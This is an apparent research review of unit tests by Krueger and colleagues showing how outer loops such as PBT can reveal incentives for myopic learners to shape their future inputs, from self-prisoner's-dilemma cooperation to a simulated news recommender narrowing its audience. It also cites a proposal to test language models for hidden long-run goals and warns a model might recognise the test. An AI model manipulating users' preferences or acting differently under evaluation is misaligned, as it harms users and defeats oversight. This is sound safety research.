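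Intervals of a few steps are unusual in practice, though. In the original form of PBT, Jaderberg and colleagues compare a learner with the others only after it has taken enough gradient steps for significant learning to occur. That gives the inner loop time to train away a habit that lowers immediate reward, so developers do not normally use the settings that produced the most cooperation. This is less reassuring when the habit lowers reward only slightly. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner only has to learn to defect, and each cooperative move lowers its immediate reward by half a point. A large model could learn a great deal between two comparisons and still keep a habit that barely lowers its reward at the current step.

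### Why an interval of one step is enough

PBT produced cooperation even at T = 1. This is consistent with a learner's current policy being correlated with its last move. In the previous section's example of five learners, a lone defector among cooperators died out.

The table shows the number of cooperators among the five learners after each outer-loop step, with no inner loop and with the best learner always overwriting the worst. To test whether cooperation can also spread from a small start, it includes the opposite case, in which one of five defectors switches to cooperation. It repeats both cases with an interval of two steps.

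| Change | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learner switches to defection, T = 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| One learner switches to defection, T = 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One learner switches to cooperation, T = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One learner switches to cooperation, T = 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

At T = 1, the lone cooperator disappears at once. It earns −1 on its first move, because it cooperates right after its own defection, and the outer loop overwrites it before the benefit arrives. So at T = 1, populations of cooperators and of defectors each resist a single agent of the other type. At T = 2, the first move after the switch no longer counts towards the score, so the lone cooperator earns 0 while the others earn −½, and its copies take over in four rounds. Longer intervals give the same counts, because the reward on the last step depends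 only on the last two moves.

The starting mix therefore matters much more at T = 1. Suppose 100 learners start out, half always cooperating and half always defecting, each in the state that its own policy produces. Under the 20% rule, all 100 cooperate after five outer-loop steps. New copies of cooperators start in bad states and score −1, but other cooperators replace them, and by then the environment has recovered. The populations in the actual test also start near the middle, with an average q of one half. A population that started close to full defection would be harder for PBT at T = 1, and the published results don't cover that case.

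These learners never act at random, which real ones do, and no training pulls them towards defection. The example shows how single-step scores can support cooperation, but the evidence that they do so despite an active inner loop comes from the experiment.

### An outer loop that sums the rewards

Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with another layer of REINFORCE to check whether a longer time span can reveal the incentive without this correlation. This outer loop directly adjusts the policy parameter to raise the sum of the rewards over the last T steps, rather than ranking and copying learners. The learners cooperated only when T was greater than 1.

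The contrast with PBT at T = 1 fits the explanation. REINFORCE credits only actions inside the interval. The move that set up the starting state lies outside it, so the outer loop cannot exploit the link between that move and the current policy. PBT compares whole learners, so it exploits the link automatically.

The previous section showed that the expected sum changes with q at a rate of T/2 − 1. At T = 1 this is −½, so both loops push towards defection, and the learners in the experiment learned to defect faster than those with no outer loop. Cooperation was higher at an interval of 100 steps than at 10, whereas under PBT longer intervals reduced it. With a longer interval, the summing outer loop sums over more steps, but in PBT the inner loop mostly just gets more time to undo the last round of selection.

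Average cooperation under the summing outer loop stayed well short of 1, while PBT came close to 1 at short intervals. A rough calculation suggests that the summing outer loop would need larger steps than the inner loop to raise cooperation to 1. If both loops take steps of the same size, the outer loop's push towards cooperation, spread over the interval, has a strength of ½ − 1/T per step, and the inner loop's push towards defection has a strength of ½. At T = 100 the two nearly cancel, but the push towards defection is slightly stronger.

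Krueger and colleagues conclude from this control that PBT is not special and that any sufficiently powerful meta-learning may reveal the incentive. Two outer loops are limited evidence for such a general claim, but they work differently, so the effect does not require copying the top fifth. In a further control, which the next section examines, a Q-learner with γ = 0 sometimes cooperated without any outer loop.

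### The possible role of the learning rate

PBT tunes the learning rate as well as copying policies. This tuning may explain part of the cooperation, because a cooperative policy lasts longer when the learning rate is low. No unit-test experiment isolates this effect, so it remains an inference from how PBT works.

The initial learning rates are spread on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1, so half of the learners start with rates below 0.1. A cooperative learner in this half is more likely than a cooperative learner with a higher rate to be near the top of the ranking when the outer loop acts. Its copies inherit its low rate along with its policy, and random changes can then lower the rate further in some of them.

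Research on ordinary tasks shows that PBT tends to drive learning rates down. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* describes how PBT lowers the rate from the start of training because each cut immediately improves accuracy. Doulazmi and colleagues call the result hyperparameter collapse. Learners with high rates lose to learners with low rates that are refining their existing solutions, and after a few rounds little exploration is left. In the prisoner's dilemma, a low rate would spread because it protects the policy rather than refining it.

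Two findings suggest that cooperation does not depend on hyperparameter tuning alone. The summing outer loop produced cooperation by changing the policy directly. In the control tasks, Doulazmi and colleagues found that a population could improve performance greatly without tuning any hyperparameters, just by copying learners that had done well by chance. A natural next experiment is to rerun the prisoner's dilemma test with copying switched on and all learning rates fixed. If cooperation fell sharply, slower learning would account for much of the outer loop's effect.

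### From a one-number policy to larger models

The design is strong because the runs that pass and the runs that fail have the same reward, environment and inner loop, and differ only in the outer loop. Krueger and colleagues take the difference in behaviour as evidence that a performance measure is an incomplete specification. The measure sets the goal, but the choice of learning algorithm helps determine the means, so adding meta-learning can change the means even when the measure stays the same.

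The same simplicity limits how far the result extends. The experimenters built the incentive into the environment, made the gain twice as large as the immediate loss and delivered it one step later. In most real tasks, nobody knows whether such an opportunity exists, and its benefits may be small, late or shared with rival learners. The tests therefore give little evidence of how often outer loops cause the problem in practice. They also don't show planning, which a learner with one parameter can't do.

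*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a later post by one of the paper's authors, proposes using the test to check whether language models are consequence-blind, meaning that they do not act on incentives to influence their environment. The test evaluates learning algorithms, but a language model is the output of one, so somebody has to communicate the goal to the model. A written prompt could do that, but a failure would be hard to interpret and might depend on the wording. The author prefers to fine-tune the model with myopic reinforcement learning in the prisoner's dilemma. If the model still cooperated, the author would regard this as "fairly strong evidence that the system is malign".

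Without further checks, cooperation does not seem enough to show that a language model is acting for the long run. A commenter objects that the model might cooperate because it is imitating a far-sighted character from its training text. The post's author suggests testing it on unfamiliar material, such as an invented language, to make imitation less likely. The author also worries that a capable model could recognise the test, since the 2020 paper is probably in its training data. The post proposes the experiment and reports no results.

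No one seems to have published a replication or extension of either unit test in 2025 or 2026. Evan Hubinger earlier wrote code that replicates parts of the prisoner's dilemma experiment, but the published evidence still comes mainly from the original runs.

The closest recent related work is a theoretical study of cooperation, *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which analyses learners that play against each other and weight future reward by a discount factor γ. In one of its repeated games, a player who cooperates gives up c in reward and the partner gains b, and a cooperative strategy is stable only if γ is greater than c/b. The same ratio applies to the self-prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating there lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the reward one step later by 1, so an ordinary learner gains from it when γ exceeds ½, and a learner with γ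 = 0 is far below that threshold.

Geng and colleagues also let agents learn which whole strategy to use, scoring each strategy by its long-run payoff against the current population. From a random start, the agents pass through constant defection and tit-for-tat, then end in a cycle of mostly generous strategies in which the cooperation rate stays close to one. This supports the idea that choosing among policies by their long-run results favours cooperation. But it is a weaker test than the 2020 one, because the long-run payoff is part of the learners' own objective and no myopic inner loop works against it.

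In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied PBT to populations of eight language models trained on reasoning and tool-use tasks. A model that fell far enough behind on a validation set received the weights of a stronger one, and its settings then changed at random. The populations outperformed eight independent runs with the same amount of compute on all four benchmarks. Unlike the unit tests, this set-up does not let a model's earlier answers change the validation tasks it meets later. Restoring the incentive to act for the long run would require an environment that persists between comparisons, such as a long-running shared codebase or a stable group of users.

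*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) cites the 2020 result as a sign that one can't always tell whether a system is truly myopic, and adds an example with no outer loop. A recommender that chooses each video separately can look short-sighted, but if it picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, it is already taking later steps into account. The paper argues that under mild assumptions this is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues, whose MONA method depends on training with γ = 0, do not cite the unit tests. Their proof concerns the incentives created by the agent's own training objective, so it would not apply if a developer trained several MONA agents and kept the one with the best real-world results.

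## A control case: cooperation by a myopic Q-learner with no outer loop

In one control experiment, Krueger and colleagues removed the outer loop. Their only change to the inner loop was to replace REINFORCE with Q-learning. A single learner played the self-prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0, and in 10 of 30 runs it still cooperated most of the time.

### What the learner stores

Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q, of how good each action is in each state. After the learner takes action a in state s and receives reward r, it updates

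Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

where s′ is the next state and α is the learning rate. Predictions of later reward enter only through the γ term, which vanishes at γ = 0. Krueger and colleagues used the sample-average method, which sets α to 1/n the nth time the learner takes an action. Each Q is then the plain average of all the rewards that followed that action.

The learner can't see its last move, so it stores only two averages, Q(cooperate) and Q(defect). It takes the action with the higher average 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random (ε = 0.1), so it takes the action with the lower average 5% of the time.

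On paper, this learner should defect. If its cooperation probability stays fixed at q, the payoffs give

Q(defect) = q − ½ and Q(cooperate) = q − 1

so defecting leads by ½ whatever q is. A learner that mostly defects has q = 0.05, which puts the averages at −0.45 and −0.95. In the runs that ended in defection, Krueger and colleagues report about −0.45 and −0.92. The small difference for cooperation is no surprise, since that average rests on few moves and includes some from the start of the run, when the learner was still cooperating.

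In the other runs, both averages stayed near −0.07 and the learner cooperated roughly 80–90% of the time. Most runs lasted 3,000 steps. Krueger and colleagues extended some to 50,000 and still saw cooperation, though they note they have not proved it would last.

### The special start

Every run ended in defection unless Krueger and colleagues gave the learners a favorable start. They gave each learner one synthetic memory of defecting right after a defection and earning −½. They also fixed the starting state as cooperative, whereas the ordinary test chooses it by coin toss.

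Some arithmetic suggests why the start matters and why runs with identical settings could end differently. Suppose Q(cooperate) begins at 0. The learner then cooperates, earning 0 each time, until its first random defection. That defection earns ½, which the synthetic memory cancels, so both averages are now 0. If the learner returns to cooperating, it earns −1 because it has just defected.

How far the −1 lowers Q(cooperate) depends on how many cooperative moves came before. After 40 of them, Q(cooperate) drops only to −0.024. The learner switches to defecting, and after three defections Q(defect) has fallen to −0.1, so it goes back to cooperating. After only four cooperative moves, the same −1 lowers Q(cooperate) to −0.2. The learner now needs five defections before cooperation looks better, and its next cooperative move earns another −1. That lowers Q(cooperate) to −0.33, and the learner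 needs about a dozen defections before it tries again. Before long Q(cooperate) is so low that the learner cooperates only at random. The first random defection comes after about 20 steps on average, but it can easily come much sooner or later.

### Why the averages can tie

Defecting is better by ½ under any fixed policy, but the learner switches policy whenever one average overtakes the other, and the averages pool rewards from before and after each switch. The next table shows the effect with invented numbers, ignoring the few steps at which the learner switches.

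| Phase | Cooperative moves | Their average reward | Defections | Their average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperating (15,000 steps) | 14,250 | −0.05 | 750 | +0.45 |
| Mostly defecting (1,000 steps) | 50 | −0.95 | 950 | −0.45 |
| Both together | 14,300 | −0.053 | 1,700 | −0.053 |

Within each phase, defecting earns ½ more. Over both phases together, the two actions earn the same, because most of the cooperative moves happened in good times and most of the defections in bad times. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

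The payoffs also determine how strong the correlation must be. Q(cooperate) equals the share of cooperative moves that followed cooperation, minus 1. Q(defect) equals the share of defections that followed cooperation, minus ½. The two Q-values are therefore equal when the first share exceeds the second by ½. Hamilton's rule gave the same threshold for relatedness in this game.

This gives a check on the reported figures. If both averages are −0.07, then 93% of cooperative moves and 43% of defections followed cooperation. Those shares imply an overall cooperation rate of 86%, which is within the range Krueger and colleagues observed.

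The tie holds because departures in either direction tend to reverse. While the learner mostly cooperates, its random defections earn ½ and Q(defect) slowly rises. Once Q(defect) overtakes Q(cooperate), the learner defects repeatedly and starts to earn −½. Q(cooperate) hardly moves during this time, because the learner rarely tries cooperating and already has a long record of it. Q(defect) soon falls below Q(cooperate) again.

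These bursts of defection can be very short. With both averages at −0.07 and n defections on record, a defection just after cooperating raises Q(defect) by about 0.57/n. The second and third defections in a row each lower it by 0.43/n, which leaves it below where it began. All these changes shrink at the same rate as n grows, so there is no obvious reason for the pattern to stop. This is a rough argument, not a proof.

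REINFORCE at γ = 0 avoids this problem because it keeps no long-run average for each action. Each update uses the latest reward and a policy that has hardly changed since the last step, so the current move carries almost no information about the previous one.

### The comparison with evidential reasoning

In Krueger and colleagues' informal account of this correlation, cooperating now is a sign of having cooperated before. Their account resembles evidential decision theory, which rates an action by the results to expect given that one takes it, even if the action doesn't cause them. Causal decision theory counts only the results the action causes, so it recommends defecting here if only the current reward matters, since nothing can change the previous move.

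The likeness is useful but limited. A Q-learner has no beliefs about its last move and no model of why its moves are correlated. Its averages also reflect a mixture of old policies, not just the one it follows now. An evidential reasoner who knew that its policy was fixed, with independent random choices at each step, would defect because there would be no correlation left to exploit. The learner also applies the same rule in every run, including the 20 that ended in defection, so whether it cooperates depends on the history to which the rule is applied.

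### Pricing programs with no weight on the future

Economists have found related behaviour in programs that set prices. A high price corresponds to cooperation, and a rival seller corresponds to the learner's past self. Some of these studies use short-sighted learners and others use far-sighted ones, so the discount factor needs checking in each study.

The clearest short-sighted case is a simulation in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022). Two firms sell the same product at a cost of 2 per unit. Customers pay up to 10 and buy from the cheaper firm, or split equally if the prices match. Each firm's program puts zero weight on future profit. It stores one value estimate for each of 100 possible prices, keeps no other record of past prices, and always charges the price with the highest estimate. All estimates start above any achievable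 profit, which makes the programs try many prices early. Competition should drive the price to 2.03 or 2.13.

| What each program updates after a sale period | Final prices over 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Only the price it charged | Median 8.34, lowest 5.06 |
| Every price, using the profit it would have earned | 2.13 in every run |
| The price it charged, plus any estimates that conflict with demand falling as price rises | 2.03 to 3.84 |

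In one run of the first kind, both firms settled at a price of 8.89, where each earned about 3.4 per period. Either firm could have earned almost 6.8 by cutting its price one notch. But the programs had tried the lower prices earlier and ended up with estimates below 3.4 for them, so they never tried them again. These prices freeze, while the Q-learner keeps cycling between actions, but both behaviors have the same cause. A program updates its estimate for an action only when it takes that action, so the estimate can reflect circumstances that have since changed.

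Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, tested how far the result extends. With the first updating rule, all 1,000 runs ended above the competitive price when there were two firms, 71.5% did with three, and 0.1% did with ten. Random exploration lowered prices less than one might expect. The median final price was 4.15 when the programs still chose at random 40% of the time after 10,000 periods, compared with 8.03 when exploration had all but stopped by then. In a version with 25 possible prices, where the programs could see last period's prices but still put zero weight on the future, the median was 8.75. Raising the discount factor to 0.95 increased it to 10, but that result involves far-sighted learners and isn't evidence about myopic ones.

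### Two learners in step

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes a cycle much closer to the Q-learner's. Two players each hold $2 and decide whether to put it into a shared pool, which grows by a factor g and is then split equally. Each player is an ε-greedy Q-learner with no memory of past moves. When both cooperate, a random defection earns more, so the estimate for defecting rises until one learner switches. The other soon follows, both earn little, and the estimate for defecting drops sharply. The estimate for cooperating still reflects the higher payoffs from when both cooperated, so both return to cooperating. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling.

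Their main simulations use γ = 0.9, which would seem to rule them out as evidence about myopic learners. But a learner without memory has only one state, so the γ term adds the same amount whichever action it updates and can't reward cooperation for its later effects. Their formula confirms this. For learners that start with identical estimates, a cooperative resting point exists only if ε is below

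1 − √((2 − g)/g)

and γ doesn't appear in it. At g = 1.8 the limit is about 0.67, far above the exploration rates that researchers normally use. They also analyse a two-price market with γ = 0 and find the same split between a competitive and a collusive outcome. If the learners update both estimates at every step, using the profit the other price would have earned, only the competitive outcome remains.

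By contrast, *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) relies on learners that look ahead. Its Q-learners remember the last round and can learn "win-stay, lose-shift", a strategy that cooperates after both players made the same move and defects otherwise. This strategy is stable only if the discount factor γ exceeds the gain from defecting on a cooperator divided by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. That ratio is above zero in every prisoner's dilemma, so the result can't occur at γ = 0. The paper's illustration uses γ = 0.6. Bertrand and colleagues distinguish this strategic cooperation from cooperation between memoryless players, which isn't sustained by a threat of retaliation.

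### Whether the cooperation lasts

Newer work casts some doubt on whether the Q-learner's cooperation would last. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, study pairs of learners that, like the one in the control experiment, track only the average past reward for each action. They prove that if the two learners' moves are uncorrelated, the competitive action always has the higher average. The long-run outcome depends on how the learners explore. Pairs that follow the same deterministic rule always end up colluding, pairs whose exploration fades sometimes do, and pairs that keep exploring at a constant rate end up competing.

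The Q-learner explores at a constant rate, so by analogy its cooperation might eventually fade, and runs of 50,000 steps can't rule that out. But the analogy is imperfect, because two separate learners explore independently and can come to favour different moves, whereas a single learner always chooses each move from nearly the same averages as the one before. Douglas and colleagues also count a pair as colluding only if, from some point on, both players' estimates always favour the high price. A learner that cooperated 86% of the time but never stopped switching would not meet that definition.

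Exploration also matters for sellers that estimate demand. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, model sellers that fit a demand curve to their own sales, ignore rivals' prices and charge the price that maximises estimated revenue in the current period, plus a small random change. In their two-seller example, the competitive price is about 1.56 and the collusive price about 2.08. When the random changes shrink over time on a schedule that suits a monopolist, some runs end near the competitive price, some near the collusive price and some in between. Prices converge to the competitive level if the changes don't shrink. Sellers that account for rivals' prices earn more than those that don't, so Wu and Zeevi conclude that ignoring rivals is not a reliable way to collude. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) also reports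 high prices from simple estimation methods "without any punishment logic or learned threats".

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) criticizes the design of memoryless programs that reached high prices in earlier studies, because they did so only when they could not explore enough. The same objection, that the learners are badly designed, could be made to all the learners discussed here. It seems a fair criticism of the programs' commercial value, but it matters less for myopia. A developer who sees a short-sighted learner give up immediate reward needs to know the cause, and poor exploration is one possible cause.

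### Attributing cooperation to an outer loop

Cooperation by a myopic learner therefore isn't enough to show that an outer loop selected for it. Krueger and colleagues can still attribute the cooperation in their main experiment to PBT, because the inner loop there was REINFORCE, which almost never cooperated on its own. If they had reported only results for the Q-learner with PBT, readers couldn't have told how much of the cooperation came from selection.

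The obvious safeguard is to run the same inner loop without the outer one, but this takes more than a few runs. If a third of runs cooperate, five runs will all defect about 13% of the time, and ten runs about 2%. The starting conditions also have to match, because the Q-learner would have looked safe from the ordinary start. PBT can create unusual starts, because a copied Q-learner would keep its averages but inherit another learner's last move.

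A sharper test would be to have the Q-learner update both averages at every step, using the reward that each action would have earned after the same last move. Q(defect) would then settle exactly ½ above Q(cooperate), whatever the learner's history. Any remaining cooperation would need another explanation, and the first to check would be selection by the outer loop.

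## Richer simulations: news recommendation, team football and tuned horizons

The learners in the unit tests have one or two parameters and have little to learn except whether to trade present reward for later reward. A real recommender must first learn who its readers are and what they like. Krueger and colleagues therefore built a simulated news site to see whether population-based training (PBT) also changes the behaviour of a learner with a more realistic task.

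### The simulated news site

The site has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type x has a loyalty g(x), which determines how often its members visit, and an interest W(x, y) in each article type y. A time step runs as follows.

1. A user visits. The chance that the user is of type x is proportional to exp(g(x)).
2. The recommender sees the user's type and puts an article of type ŷ at the top of the page. It draws ŷ at random from its own predicted click probabilities.
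3. The user clicks on an article. The chance of a click on type y is proportional to exp(W(x, y)), whatever is at the top.
4. The user type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article: g(x) ← g(x) + α₁·W(x, ŷ).
5. Its interest in the top article always grows: W(x, ŷ) ← W(x, ŷ) + α₂. The program then rescales the type's ten interests so that their squares add up to 1, which slightly weakens its interest in everything else.

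Step 4 changes who visits and step 5 changes what they like, so the site can undergo both kinds of auto-induced distributional shift. The top article doesn't affect the click at the same step, so the recommender can benefit from its own influence only later.

In the main runs, α₁ was 0.03 and α₂ was 0.003. If a user type's interest in the top article is 0.8, each visit adds 0.024 to its loyalty, and 29 visits double its odds of turning up compared with a type that has stayed away. Interests change much more slowly. Even if the recommender always shows a user type the same kind of article, its interest in that kind takes about 310 visits to climb from 0.5 to 0.9. The audience should therefore narrow well before its tastes change much. In the experiment, a single user type typically dominated the site after a few hundred steps.

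The recommender is a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. Gradient descent trains it to predict the current click, so its inner loop is myopic. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 of these learners side by side, each with its own copy of the site and the same initial users. They ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 without, using matching random seeds. PBT acted every 10 steps and ranked the learners by accuracy.

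This version of PBT only copied networks and did not tune hyperparameters, so its effect cannot come from spreading low learning rates. In the unit tests, PBT might have protected cooperative policies that way.

With PBT, the learners became accurate sooner and reached higher accuracy. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more in total. Krueger and colleagues ran the simulation until the user mix settled, to check that the extra shift was not just temporary. They measured the change in the user mix by its KL divergence from the starting mix, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and the change in interests by the angle between each user type's old and new interests.

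### Separating better prediction from a revealed incentive

More shift under PBT doesn't by itself show that the outer loop revealed an incentive. An accurate recommender shows people what they like, which raises their loyalty, and the types with the strongest interests gain loyalty fastest. Any method that speeds up learning would therefore also speed up the shift, even if no learner gave up a correct prediction for later gain.

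To deal with this, Krueger and colleagues compared shift at equal accuracy. Learners trained with PBT caused more shift than the others above about 60% accuracy and less below it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that PBT reveals.

Timing could explain part of the same pattern. Shift builds up over a run, and the comparison pools all time steps. Learners with PBT pass through the low accuracies early, when their users have hardly changed, and then spend most of the run at high accuracies while shift keeps growing. Copying may also add to the shift without any foresight. A network trained on one copy of the site is copied to another, where the users have developed differently, and it may push their interests towards what it already predicts well.

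A cleaner test would stop training, give recommenders of equal skill the same new users and measure how quickly each one narrows the audience. It could also count how often each recommender shows an article that the user is unlikely to want. In the self-prisoner's dilemma, every cooperative move visibly gives up half a point. On the news site, showing a loyal type its favourite article improves accuracy both now and later, so much of the shift involves no sacrifice. The simulation is therefore weaker evidence than the unit tests about what the outer loop selects for, but better evidence about what the results might look like in a product.

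The size of the effect also depends on how Krueger and colleagues built the site. They stress that the site produces shift by construction, and that the experiment shows only that an outer loop can increase it. The results look similar across settings as long as the user types start out about equally common and loyalty changes faster than interests. When interests change quickly, the recommender has to relearn its predictions. Krueger and colleagues conjecture that tastes must change smoothly for the outer loop to favour exploiting the shift. Nobody knows whether real audiences meet these conditions. Context swapping, which worked in the unit tests, did not noticeably reduce the shift here.

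Under the published equations, no recommender could predict clicks with the reported 60% accuracy. After the rescaling in step 5, no article can have more than about a 24% chance of a click, because the ten interests are too small for the exponential rule to separate them sharply. The actual program probably used a sharper click rule than the printed one, or measured accuracy in another way. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to settle this first, because the sharpness of the click rule also determines how much a recommender gains from an audience with strong tastes.

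### An outer loop that tunes the discount factor

So far, the discount factor has stayed at zero and the outer loop has selected among the habits of myopic learners. An outer loop can also raise the discount factor, so that the inner loop trains far-sighted behaviour directly.

Researchers tune γ because a low value makes reinforcement learning faster and more stable, but one that is too low leads to poor policies. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) describe an older method that starts with γ = 0 and raises it once learning is going well. They replaced such manual schedules with an outer loop that adjusts γ by gradient descent while a single learner trains.

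1. The learner updates its parameters from θ to θ′ using some recent experience and the current γ.
2. The outer loop tests θ′ on different experience. It scores the result with a fixed discount factor of its own, γ′.
3. It calculates how a slightly different γ would have changed θ′, and how that change would have affected the score.
4. It moves γ in the direction that would have raised the score.

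If J′ is the score, the change in γ is proportional to (∂J′/∂θ′)·(∂θ′/∂γ). The outer loop never compares whole learners, so it doesn't need a population of them.

In the self-prisoner's dilemma, cooperating loses ½ now and gains 1 at the next step, so an inner loop with discount factor γ pushes cooperation up or down in proportion to γ − ½. The outer objective has a fixed discount factor γ′, so extra cooperation changes it in proportion to γ′ − ½. A higher γ makes the inner update more favourable to cooperation, so the outer loop raises γ when γ′ is above ½. Once γ also passes ½, the inner loop trains the learner to cooperate. If γ′ is 0, the outer loop lowers γ. So γ′ determines how far ahead the learner ends up looking, even if the developers start γ near zero.

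Xu and colleagues first tried the method on a small prediction problem in which states with a reliable reward of 0.1 alternate with states whose reward is pure noise. They let γ differ from state to state. The outer loop learned a high γ for the reliable states and a low γ for the noisy ones, where cutting off later rewards makes the prediction steadier.

They then tested a single tuned γ on 57 Atari games, with 200 million frames of play per game. Each game began from a position taken from human play. Scores are medians across the games, where 100% is human level.

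| Discount factor (fixed γ, or γ′ in the outer loop) | γ fixed | γ tuned | γ and λ tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 144% | 233% | 222% |
| 0.995 | 212% | 268% | 293% |

Here λ is a second setting that controls how much the learner relies on its own predictions of later reward instead of the rewards it has received. Tuning γ helped in both rows, but so did raising the fixed value from 0.99 to 0.995. The learner also had to receive the current γ as an input. Without it, the median at γ′ = 0.995 fell to 183%, below the score with γ fixed. One danger of changing γ is that the learner's estimates of future reward still reflect the old horizon afterwards.

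The Atari results show that an outer loop can tune the horizon in large-scale training and that developers have a strong incentive to let it. They don't show a myopic learner becoming far-sighted, because these learners had long horizons from the start. Xu and colleagues also mention in a footnote that the outer objective could use a longer horizon than the original problem, perhaps one that spans many episodes. Such an outer loop would directly favour settings that help in later episodes, although developers often use the end of an episode to mark the limit of what a learner should optimise for.

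Later work gives the outer loop even more freedom. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020), a second neural network takes in rewards, discount factors and estimates of future value, and learns the objective that the first network trains on. As a result, we can no longer read the learner's horizon from a single number.

An ordinary tuned γ is at least easy to check. A developer who wants a myopic learner can fix γ at 0 and not let the outer loop change it, as Krueger and colleagues did in the unit tests. The outer loop then can't lengthen the learner's horizon by raising γ, but it can still select among habits.

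### Simulated footballers with evolved rewards

PBT can tune discount factors too. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) used PBT to train simulated footballers to play two against two. The players are simple bodies that can accelerate, turn, jump and kick the ball by spinning. They choose an action every 0.05 seconds, and a match ends at the first goal or after 45 seconds, so it can last up to 900 actions.

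The population had 32 learners, each training independently. For every match, the program drew four of them at random, so each learner's teammates and opponents kept changing. The outer loop rated the learners by match results, using the Elo system from chess. When a learner's expected win rate against a randomly chosen rival fell below 47%, it copied the rival's network. It also inherited each of the rival's hyperparameters with probability one half, and some of them then changed at random.

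Those hyperparameters included the learner's internal rewards. Besides scoring and conceding, a learner could earn reward for moving towards the ball and for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. PBT adjusted the weight of each reward, and in some versions each reward had its own discount factor. Since the outer loop ranked learners only by match results, an internal reward could spread only through learners that won.

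The evolved discount factor rose over training. When each reward had its own discount factor, those for goals and for moving the ball towards goal rose, while the one for running to the ball soon fell to a short-sighted level. The weight on that reward also fell. The penalty for conceding shrank almost to zero early on and recovered later, so the players first learned to attack and then to defend.

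Selecting for match wins could favour a longer horizon. A goal 20 seconds away is 400 actions away, so it is discounted to about 2% of its value at γ = 0.99 but to 45% at γ = 0.998. A learner with the higher γ therefore receives a much stronger training signal for the pass that begins a long attack, and it may then win more matches.

The players did learn to work as a team. Passes of more than 10 metres became much more common, and eventually as frequent as interceptions over the same distance. Liu and colleagues also tested a situation where one player has the ball, two opponents stand in front, and a teammate waits on one side. Early in training, the player usually tried to dribble through alone. Across tests with the teammate on the left and on the right, there were 31 successful passes and 190 interceptions at that stage. By the end of training, there were 132 successful passes and 51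 interceptions.

The footballers were not myopic, though. Each one maximised discounted reward over the match, including reward for its team's goals, so its inner loop already favoured some actions whose rewards came later. When Liu and colleagues describe a move away from "myopically optimizing" the simple rewards, they mean that the balance between internal rewards changed. The study is evidence that an outer loop can lengthen the horizon of learners that already look ahead, but it doesn't show that selection can make learners with γ = 0 play as a team.

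It is also unclear how much the rising discount factor contributed to the teamwork. Liu and colleagues compared versions with and without PBT and found that PBT quickly improved play, but they did not test holding γ fixed while everything else evolved. When they repeated one experiment with three random seeds, they listed the entropy cost and one of the learning rates as the settings that evolved consistently, but not γ. Versions with a separate discount factor for each reward did best in a tournament between the trained teams, but did less well in the long run against a fixed set of opponents.

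If an outer loop can change the rewards used in a learner's inner loop, developers can't tell what the learner is training for just by reading the reward function they wrote. In the football study, the change was deliberate, and it was easy to inspect because the evolved rewards had only a few named weights.

### Outer loops are often short-sighted in training

Researchers who use outer loops to tune hyperparameters more often complain that the loops make training more short-sighted, although these examples may suggest that outer loops generally have the opposite effect.

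Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied outer loops that tune the learning rate by gradient descent. Each outer update requires some inner training, so researchers keep this horizon short, often around 100 steps, and hope that the resulting learning rate also suits a much longer run. Wu and colleagues found that the learning rates chosen this way were too small by several orders of magnitude. With horizons of 100 or even 1,000 steps, training sometimes became very slow.

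The cause is a trade-off between reducing noise and making progress. Suppose the loss is steep in one direction, with a curvature of 1, and shallow in another, with a curvature of 0.01. Each training example shifts the minimum by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. Earlier training at a learning rate of 0.5 has left the steep parameter jittering around its best value, while the shallow one is still 10 units away. The expected loss, excluding noise that no learner could remove, starts at 0.67 and then changes as follows.

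| Learning rate | Loss after 10 steps | Loss after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

A lower rate reduces the jitter almost at once, so an outer loop that compares losses after 10 steps selects it. But the lower rate also slows progress in the shallow direction, and by step 100 the higher rate gives a lower loss. Keeping the rate at 0.5 for 100 steps and then cutting it to 0.05 works better still, bringing the loss down to 0.20 after 30 more steps. Wu and colleagues prove that the short-sighted choice is best in a problem of this type if there is no noise, or if all directions have the same curvature and noise, but neural network training usually meets neither condition.

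PBT has the same problem when it tunes learning rates. In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg report that an image classifier reached 71.7% accuracy when trained with the best learning-rate schedules PBT had found, and 76.6% with a schedule set by hand.

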